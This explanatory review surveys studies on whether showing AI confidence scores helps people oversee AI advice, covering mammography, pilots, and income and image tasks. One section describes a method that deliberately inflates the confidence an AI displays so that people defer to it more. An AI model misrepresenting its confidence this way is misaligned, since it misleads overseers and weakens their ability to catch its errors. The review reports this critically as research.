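At the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in late 2026, researchers presented a system that comes closer to a true confidence display. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes it through an interview with Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital. Bahl complains that standard mammography programs score the likelihood of cancer but don't show radiologists how much to trust the score.

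The new system puts each mammogram into one of three zones. The AI's positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The label therefore indicates whether the AI is likely to be right, without giving a percentage.

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
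|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with reliability zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of patients cleared who really have no cancer. There were no statistically significant differences in specificity or AUC.

Unlike most other studies, this one compares AI that gives a reliability signal with standard AI that gives a malignancy score without one. Human readers apparently took part, because the results include unassisted reading and Bahl calls for "larger reader studies". But Hall doesn't say how many readers or mammograms the study included, or whether the "standard AI" figures come from radiologists using the AI or from the AI alone. The article's summary also gives the new system's sensitivity as 93% instead of 95%.

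The test set was probably small and very unlike ordinary screening. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, so there may have been as few as 60 readings of cancers. Unassisted reading had a sensitivity of 61.7% and a negative predictive value of 66.4%, which implies that around half of the mammograms showed cancer, if specificity was ordinary. Cancer is much rarer in screening, so most of the system's positive predictions there could be false alarms, and a "reliable" label on them would mean something quite different. The result justifies a larger trial, but it isn't yet enough to tell whether reliability labels improve oversight.

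### Risk scores in screening programmes

Screening researchers have mostly used AI scores to decide who reads a mammogram. In a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center, the AI estimated the probability of malignancy and separately measured its own uncertainty. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists decided (HealthDay, *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload*, 2025).

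The researchers applied this rule to more than 40,000 examinations that radiologists had already read. It would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). No radiologist saw the AI's uncertainty, so the study didn't test how people react when it is displayed.

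Two of the examinations illustrate why a probability of disease is a poor substitute for a measure of reliability. Healthcare in Europe reports that the AI gave one woman a malignancy score of 44 and would not have recalled her, but it classed this prediction as uncertain, so the rule would have sent her mammogram to radiologists. Another woman, aged 52, had a score of 30, which the AI classed as certain. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI would have missed her cancer, and no radiologist would have checked her mammogram.

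Routing can also rely on the risk score alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, discusses a study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each one. Under the study's proposal, the AI would read every examination first, and only those with high risk scores would go on to a radiologist. In the study's retrospective analysis, a strategy of this kind could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

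The Swedish MASAI trial used AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read an examination, and it also let the radiologists see the scores. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk examinations. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

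MASAI's higher cancer detection rate could therefore have come from the marks, the scores, or better use of the second reader. The score also measured cancer risk, not the AI's reliability.

To isolate the effect of displaying scores, a trial would have to route every examination the same way, show all readers the same marks, and hide the scores from a random half of them. Even then, readers without scores could infer something about them from the routing. Under MASAI's rule, a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read a mammogram also knows that the AI didn't give it the highest score.

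## Do people decide better with a confidence score than without one?

In most experiments that compare the two, people decide about as well without a confidence score as with one. The differences that did appear were usually small, and sometimes the score made decisions worse. The radiology studies lacked this comparison, but several teams have run it outside medicine. In those experiments, the score often affected when people followed the advice, but it had much less effect on how many of their final answers were right.

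### Pilots with an icing aid

The best early result came from an aviation study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, some with an automated aid and some without. Ice on an aircraft's wings calls for roughly the opposite response to ice on its tail, so a pilot who misjudges the problem can make it worse. Pilots with the aid did better than those without it when the aid was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when the aid gave instructions instead of just reporting the icing condition.

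*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether a confidence display helps people decide better. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network decision aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The display showed both the current confidence level and its recent trend, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

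The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Each group had only 15 pilots, but the comparison was demanding because the pilots without the display still knew the aid's overall reliability. The benefit must have come from knowing how the aid's confidence varied. However, a pilot can learn more from a display that changes during a flight than from a fixed score. If confidence falls after the pilot's first response, the pilot learns that the diagnosis was probably wrong while there is still time to try something else. The pilots could also check the diagnosis against the aircraft's behavior. Most later experiments gave people a single score and no other information to check.

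### Why better-placed trust did not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score could guide people's trust without improving their decisions. In the study, 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, they made a prediction, saw some information from an AI, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

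Only half of the workers saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Within each half, some saw the AI's prediction before choosing, while others had to decide whether to trust it without seeing it. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

Workers who saw the scores followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those without scores followed it about equally often at every level. Nine more workers saw an explanation of the prediction, a chart of how much each fact had contributed, and they too followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence.

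The scores therefore made trust follow the AI's reliability, as designers hope, but they didn't significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the AI found the same cases hard. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate in every confidence band, although its lead was smaller in the low bands.

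When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is more accurate than the person within a band of confidence scores, it must be right in more than half of their disagreements there. A worker with only the AI's confidence to go on would therefore have done best by ignoring the scores and accepting every answer, even those with 55% confidence. Low scores encouraged workers to use their own judgement on cases where it was even less reliable than the AI's. High scores encouraged them to accept good advice, but they had usually reached the same answer already.

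Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a second AI without the most important fact, marital status, and telling them so. This made no significant difference to the workers' accuracy. But the second AI was still right on 83% of ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full version, so knowing marital status can't have helped the workers much.

People can add more when they know things the AI doesn't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did separately.

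Even if the person and the AI were both perfectly calibrated, decisions wouldn't necessarily improve. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed rule for combining the confidence of two calibrated predictors will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exception is always deferring to the same predictor.

The income experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 36 people per group and 40 decisions per person, chance could produce a difference of about three percentage points.

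### Classifiers worse and better than people

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether the effect of displaying confidence depends on how good the AI is. In the experiment, 135 online workers each sorted 192 pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Visual noise made most of the pictures hard to recognize. The workers gave an answer, saw advice from an AI classifier, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one.

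Each worker used one of three classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. For 66 of the workers, the screen shaded the categories in green, with darker shades for those the classifier gave a higher probability. The other 69 saw only the classifier's top choice, always in the same shade of green.

| Classifier | Effect of the display on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
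|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | no significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. For example, if workers were right 70% of the time without the display, they would be right about 64% of the time with it when using the worst classifier, and about 73% when using the best.

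With the best classifier, workers who saw its confidence changed their answers less often and were right more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that workers who were sure of their own answer kept it when they could see that the classifier was unsure. With the worst classifier, the display led people to change more answers and get more of them wrong. With the middle one, they changed more answers with no clear effect on accuracy. The good and bad changes may have cancelled out, or people may have moved from one wrong answer to another, which is easy with 16 categories.

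The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't show whether the display did harm because the advice was often wrong or because the shading was misleading. All three classifiers began as the same image-recognition network. The researchers gave the least accurate one no further training for this task, the middle one a little, and the most accurate one much more, so the classifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration. Separating the effects of accuracy and calibration would require an inaccurate classifier with well-calibrated confidence, or an accurate one with misleading confidence.

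In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, an inaccurate AI with informative confidence helped people as much as a more accurate one did. Low accuracy alone needn't make a display harmful, so misleading confidence is the more likely cause of the harm here. But everyone in the dot experiment saw a score, and experiments that vary only calibration are a better test of this explanation.

Besides a confidence score, the shading gave people the classifier's second and third choices, which the other group never saw. A worker who couldn't make out a picture might have found the right category among these or picked another wrong one.

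The benefit with the best classifier is less certain than the other effect. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 28%, which is about as narrow as it would be if every decision were independent. But each worker made 192 decisions, and each of the two groups that used this classifier had only 20 or 21 workers, so one group may simply have been better at recognizing noisy pictures.

This small gain is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' null result. Both AIs were more accurate than the people they advised, and the income experiment could easily have failed to detect a gain of three points.

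### A small gain and two null results

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found a small benefit in a larger experiment. In it, 445 people predicted incomes, credit risks or students' grades with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a graphic of how uncertain it was. Accuracy was highest with the graphic, but the difference from the prediction alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, adding the graphic improved accuracy about a quarter as much as adding the prediction had.

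The uncertainty estimates may have been better than those of a system in actual use. The researchers ran the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of each case to see how much its answer varied, then used the correct answers to check the quality of the estimates before showing them to anyone. They acknowledge that this check isn't possible when nobody knows the answers in advance.

The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone, and 7 of the 148 who also saw the graphic, were more accurate than the AI. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by copying the AI, so the graphic could have raised accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between four ways of drawing the uncertainty.

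*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports how people responded to wrong advice. Fifty people without medical training judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right about 12 of the images. One group saw no confidence score, another saw the AI's original percentage, a third saw a percentage corrected for overconfidence, and a fourth saw the corrected figure as a frequency ("In 100 samples like this…"). The table covers the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

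| Confidence display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Original percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The over-reliance rate was higher with each of the three displays than without one, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.722). With about 20 decisions in each row, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

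Only the frequency format made people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident. But an overseer who follows confidence more closely is also more likely to accept a wrong answer that the AI is confident in. In one of its three wrong answers, the AI called a cancer harmless, originally with 94% confidence, although 86% of the participants had recognized the cancer on their own.

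The frequency format did reduce false reassurance. When a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence on average rose by 13 points without a display but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency format. This doubt had little chance to affect decisions, because people had no way to investigate further and, across all groups, changed their answer in only 6 of the 375 cases where the AI had agreed with them.

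Vaccaro and colleagues looked for an effect of displaying confidence across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did better with AI than alone by an average of 0.59 standard deviations when they saw the AI's confidence and 0.66 when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A benefit in some settings could also cancel out harm in others.

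Their review includes an image-sorting experiment in which AI confidence improved accuracy without being displayed. The AI estimated how confident a person would be about each image. It sorted the images where its own confidence was higher than that estimate and gave the person the rest. This division produced 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

### Scores when people and AI disagree

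Many newer experiments show everyone a confidence score, so they can't test whether the score improves decisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), for example, gave 270 people an income task like Zhang and colleagues' to see whether the AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves. A recent picture-puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues did include people who saw no signal, and it found no clear benefit from showing doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty.

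A trivia tournament suggests one reason why real scores add so little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI teammates built on language models. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Every team saw the scores, so the tournament can't show whether players decide better with them than without them.

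When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. In one case, the players correctly answered "nitrogen". One AI agreed with 87% confidence, while the other wrongly suggested "carbon" with 93% confidence.

A confidence score is most useful when a person and the AI disagree, because people rarely change an answer that the AI shares. The AI answers easy questions confidently and correctly, which can raise the score's AUROC across all answers. But people usually get those questions right too, so most disagreements are about harder ones. A good overall AUROC can therefore overstate how much the score will help.

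The players nevertheless gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%.

### How closely these tasks resemble oversight

In all these experiments, a confidence score affected people's willingness to follow the AI more than their accuracy. Accuracy improved most clearly when the AI was better at the task than the people it advised and its confidence helped predict whether it was right. But accuracy on these tasks is only a rough measure of oversight, where the aim is to catch the AI's mistakes.

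An overseer can usually investigate a doubtful answer by opening a file, repeating a test or asking a colleague. The volunteers had only a short list of facts or a single picture, so they had little to investigate when confidence was low. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people took about as long with the uncertainty graphic as without it. Experiments like these could therefore miss the main way a score might help. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could act on their doubts and watch what happened, which may be why the display helped them.

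The experiments could also have missed harm for other reasons. Many of the volunteers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. An overseer who reviews finished work often sees the AI's answer first, and a high score might then stop them from forming their own view. In several of the experiments, the AI was also wrong in about a fifth or a quarter of cases, which gives people much more reason to stay alert than a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

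In the income, noisy-picture and uncertainty-graphic experiments, people learned the right answer after every case, so they could judge the AI's reliability without a score. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Overseers often get this feedback late or never, so they may depend more on the score. Whether that helps or hurts them would depend on whether the score is informative.

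Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) object in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that much of the research relies on students, artificial tasks and yes-or-no choices. They propose an experiment in which 150 working adults would choose the right reply to a customer's email from eight options. One group would see the AI's confidence as a number, another as arrows, and a third not at all. This would be closer to ordinary office work, but the participants would still be choosing answers with an AI's help. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments had a task more like an overseer's, because they checked what a language model had written.

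## What happens when the AI is confident and wrong?

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the AI reports high confidence in it than when it reports low confidence. In an experiment on predicting incomes, people were worse at catching the AI's confident errors when they saw its confidence than when they didn't. With enough feedback, people can learn to discount an overconfident AI. In another experiment, though, a warning and a little practice made people reject more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

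### High confidence on wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, people answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers simulated the AI, scripting its suggestions so that exactly half were right. That was still much better than people working alone, who got about 26% right in a pilot study.

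On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the AI's suggestion, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the label was mismatched, showing high confidence for a wrong answer or low confidence for a right one. The other five suggestions were labeled medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers on the matched puzzles, and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

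The researchers also calculated two measures of bias. For automation bias, they took the cases where a person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and divided the odds of ending with a wrong answer by the odds of keeping the right one. For "conservatism bias", they took the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and divided the odds of ending wrong by the odds of ending right. A value of 1 would mean both outcomes were equally common.

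| Label and suggestion | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Mismatched | 0.46 | 6.29 |

Read as simple ratios, these values mean that people gave up a right answer roughly one time in eight when the AI's wrong suggestion had low confidence, and one time in three when it had high confidence. They failed to benefit from a right suggestion about six times in seven when it had low confidence, and about one time in three when it had high confidence.

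The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so a label's effect is mixed up with the difficulty of the few puzzles that carried it. Automation bias was lowest for medium confidence (0.07), but if only the labels mattered, it should have fallen between the values for low and high confidence. This could be chance, since the confidence intervals for medium and low overlap, or people may have been surer of their own answers on the medium-confidence puzzles.

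Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated" and conclude that AI systems need well-calibrated confidence. But calibration describes a set of answers, not a single one. Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors, and by this experiment's definition, all of them are miscalibrated. An AI would produce only matched cases if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and its overseer could then reject every low-confidence answer. Better calibration therefore can't be expected to produce the 20-point gain.

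The experiment is better evidence of how readily people follow labels that carry little information. Excluding the medium ones, the labels pointed the right way on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, yet people still used them to decide which suggestions to accept. They also rated confident advice as more useful, giving high-confidence suggestions an average of 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 4 and low-confidence suggestions 1.87. Ratings for matched and mismatched suggestions differed much less (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who judged a display by users' ratings would therefore have a reason to make the AI sound confident.

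The experiment shows that a misleading label does more harm than a truthful one. It can't show whether people would have done better with no label, because nobody saw the suggestions without one.

### Confident errors with and without a score

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. After ten practice cases, 272 online participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and they learned the right answer every time. One group worked without AI. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. One of these groups saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy on similar people.

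The researchers trained a second program to predict where the AI would go wrong. This program sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

| What people saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
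| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People who saw only the prediction are a fairer comparison for judging a display. Compared with them, showing confidence added 3.5 points and showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5. The standard error of each difference is about 1.7 points, so the gain from showing confidence is borderline significant, and the gain from showing accuracy could easily be due to chance.

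The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these so that in four of them both the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were misleadingly high, and in the other four both were low. Their regression results can be converted into approximate rates for a typical participant:

| | Prediction only | With confidence | With accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
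| Right predictions accepted | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Low-confidence errors caught | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Confident errors caught | 16% | 6% | 9% |

The score made people better at catching low-confidence errors, by about 12 points, and worse at catching high-confidence ones, by about 9. Both changes were statistically significant. By the break-even formula, the score would reduce the number of errors caught if more than about 56% of them were high-confidence. Here exactly half were, so the effects nearly cancelled out. A typical participant caught about 2.1 of the eight errors without the score and 2.2 with it.

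Almost all of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from the 32 cases where the AI was right. People accepted about 30.8 of these predictions when they saw the confidence score, and 29.6 when they didn't. The score would have barely helped an overseer whose job is to stop the AI's errors, and a larger share of the errors that got through would have been ones made with high confidence.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same study to recommend changes to software for doctors. It concludes that showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy didn't. It describes the information about similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

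The original results support the conclusion about overall accuracy but little of the claim about confident errors. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases had about 1.9 times the odds of following a confident error as people who saw only the prediction. For people who saw a confidence score, the odds were about 2.8 times as high as with the prediction alone. Showing accuracy on similar cases was thus less harmful than showing a confidence score but still worse than showing only the prediction, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. Participants who saw a confidence score were also more accurate on average than those who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases.

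Showing past performance could still be useful, because it could expose weaknesses that an AI's confidence doesn't reflect. If a program often misreads scans from one type of machine but remains confident about them, a record of its errors on that machine would reveal the problem. The income experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers chose cases where confidence and past performance were both high or both low. A fair test would use cases where one is high and the other is low. It would also need doctors, since the participants in the income experiment were laypeople reading short tables of facts about strangers.

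### Do people notice that an AI is overconfident?

An overseer could avoid some of this harm by noticing that the AI is generally overconfident and discounting its stated confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this in two experiments with 126 participants each. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than people working alone (65%). Its stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

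In the first experiment, people practised on ten photos, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more photos. They were never told the right answers. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice, people also learned whether each answer was right, and afterwards they saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem correctly (31 of 42 for overconfidence and 32 of 42 for underconfidence). But this did little for their accuracy:

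| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI, without warning or feedback | Gain with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI was overconfident by ten points, its benefit fell by about 40%, and the warning and feedback recovered almost none of that loss. The loss was modest in absolute terms, between one and two photos out of 30.

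To see why, Li and colleagues compared how often people misused the AI by accepting its wrong answers and how often they disused it by rejecting its right ones. Without a warning, the misuse rate was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. With the warning and feedback, misuse of the overconfident AI fell to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. (These can't be plain shares of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected. If they were, people with the well-calibrated AI would have adopted only about 28% of its advice, and their adoption rate was 57%. The rates are still useful for comparing groups.)

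People apparently took the warning about the AI's confidence as a reason to doubt its answers too. They rated its accuracy lower than people in the first experiment did, although it was right just as often. When the AI was underconfident, the warning should have led people to accept more of its answers, but neither misuse nor disuse changed significantly.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI that people used was overconfident by only 10 points, so anyone who took the example as a guide would have corrected for twice the real error. People could directly use a statement such as "when this system shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", but neither experiment tested one.

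The second experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. And as in the logic-puzzle experiment, every participant saw a confidence score, so Li and colleagues' data don't show whether a score that is ten points too high is better or worse than none. They mention hiding miscalibrated confidence as an option, but object that this would lose the benefits of telling people about uncertainty.

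### How much feedback it takes

In the later experiment by Li and Steyvers, people judged whether an AI was right and got immediate feedback over 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

However, the task made learning unusually easy. Participants had to decide whether the AI had correctly named the most common colour in an animation of dots, but the colours were equally common, so the confidence score was their only useful information. The score also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge who knew the pattern would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants only had to learn that the dividing line was near 75%, not 50%.

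Li and Steyvers also reversed the score for one group, so that the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and wrong when it was high. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern within 50 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Many of them began to ignore the score but never learned to read it backwards. A real system's confidence is unlikely to be reversed everywhere, but it could be reversed for a particular kind of case, such as a rare disease that closely resembles a common one, and an overseer would probably be slow to notice.

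Without feedback, people may not learn that an AI is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false answers over repeated conversations. When people never learned the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The experiments tested the effect of an adviser's record and didn't include confidence scores, but an overseer without feedback faces the same difficulty. An error that the overseer accepts looks just like a right answer, so the overseer can't learn from it to doubt the next one.

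When people discover confident errors, their trust can fall and stay low for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five miscalibrated answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions, especially if the AI had been confident and wrong. The lower trust then made people and the AI less effective together. When the AI was miscalibrated on only one type of question, people lost trust in it mainly on that type. This is more selective than the general distrust in the photo experiment, and close to what an overseer should do. It suggests that people correct better when they can see which answers the AI gets wrong than when somebody tells them it is overconfident.

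### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) dispute that an AI's confidence should match its accuracy. They argue that people sometimes decide better when an AI appears more confident than it is, because they otherwise make too little use of good advice.

Participants first gave thousands of responses to questions with two possible answers on four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income. They moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time or more. Participants changed only about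 half of their responses after seeing the advice.

The researchers trained a program on this data to predict how people would respond to advice. They then used it to search for the most helpful way to exaggerate the confidence, using a formula with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

log(odds shown) = α × log(odds estimated by the AI) + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the AI's real confidence. A positive β raises every score. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, 50% confidence appears as 73%, 70% as 86%, and 90% as 96%. This damages calibration but not discrimination, since the order of the answers stays the same.

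Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their best version of exaggerated confidence on new participants, who saw either that or the AI's real confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on most of the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the American and British results were combined (p = 0.009).

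The benefit is easy to understand for the paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the advice would be right about five times as often as the person when the two disagreed. Anything that made people defer to the advice more often would then raise their accuracy, but it could also lower their catch rate, which the experiment didn't measure.

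The benefit also depends on the AI being much better than the person. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and only 0.7 points at 75%. This may explain why overconfidence did harm in Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment. The AI there was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so people had little to gain from agreeing with it more often.

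The main objection is that exaggerating the AI's confidence misinforms the person responsible for the decision. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user" and say the method is not ready for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a developer with a stake in the outcome could use the same technique to push people into choices that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues warn that when people can't tell the score is wrong, the technique could worsen both automation bias and the rejection of correct advice.

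Exaggeration may also stop working once people get to know the system. The participants never learned which answers were right, and the method assumes that people's reactions don't change over time. Overseers who get feedback could learn to discount the scores, as the participants in the dot experiment did, or could lose trust in the AI's answers as well. Until then, overseers who use the score to decide what to check will skip some answers they would otherwise have checked. Someone who checks everything below 80% would check an answer with 70% confidence, but would let it through if the screen showed 86%.

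## Does confidence expressed in words work like a score?

Confidence expressed in words works like a score in that people accept fewer answers when the AI sounds unsure. But even when a designer hasn't added a score, people checking an AI assistant's work can take the tone and length of any written answer as signs of confidence. These signs are often a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

In the picture-puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, one group read only GPT-4.1's ordinary messages, with no score and no added expression of doubt. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at an average of 85.5 out of 100, although only 36% of its picks in the study were right. They accepted 79% of the right picks and 78% of the wrong ones.

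### Confidence inferred from a label or a fast answer

People infer confidence even when an AI writes nothing. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched a "robot" and "another person" choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each choice seemed from 0 to 100. The same formulas generated both agents' choices and response times, yet participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. Faster choices also seemed more confident, as did correct choices on easier images.

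In the third experiment, the agents differed only in whether the instructions called them a person or a computer algorithm, and the algorithm still seemed more confident (57 compared with 48). The gap was smaller in a quiz about countries' populations (63 compared with 59), and there was no overall gap when the agents judged emotions in faces.

Colombatto and Fleming think the gap comes from people's beliefs about what AI is good at. To test this, they showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When both then performed equally well, the one with the better record seemed about four points more confident.

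In another of the experiments, people could change their own answer after seeing advice, and they switched more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. But they didn't rate the adviser's confidence, so they may have switched more often because they expected the algorithm to be more accurate.

How quickly a person answers is a reasonable cue to their confidence, but a chatbot's speed depends partly on how busy its servers are. The agents in these experiments didn't write any text, so the experiments can't show how much speed matters when there is also an answer to read.

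### What readers learn from an explanation

An AI's explanation may do little to help readers judge whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). The models answered exam or trivia questions and explained their answers. Each participant read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

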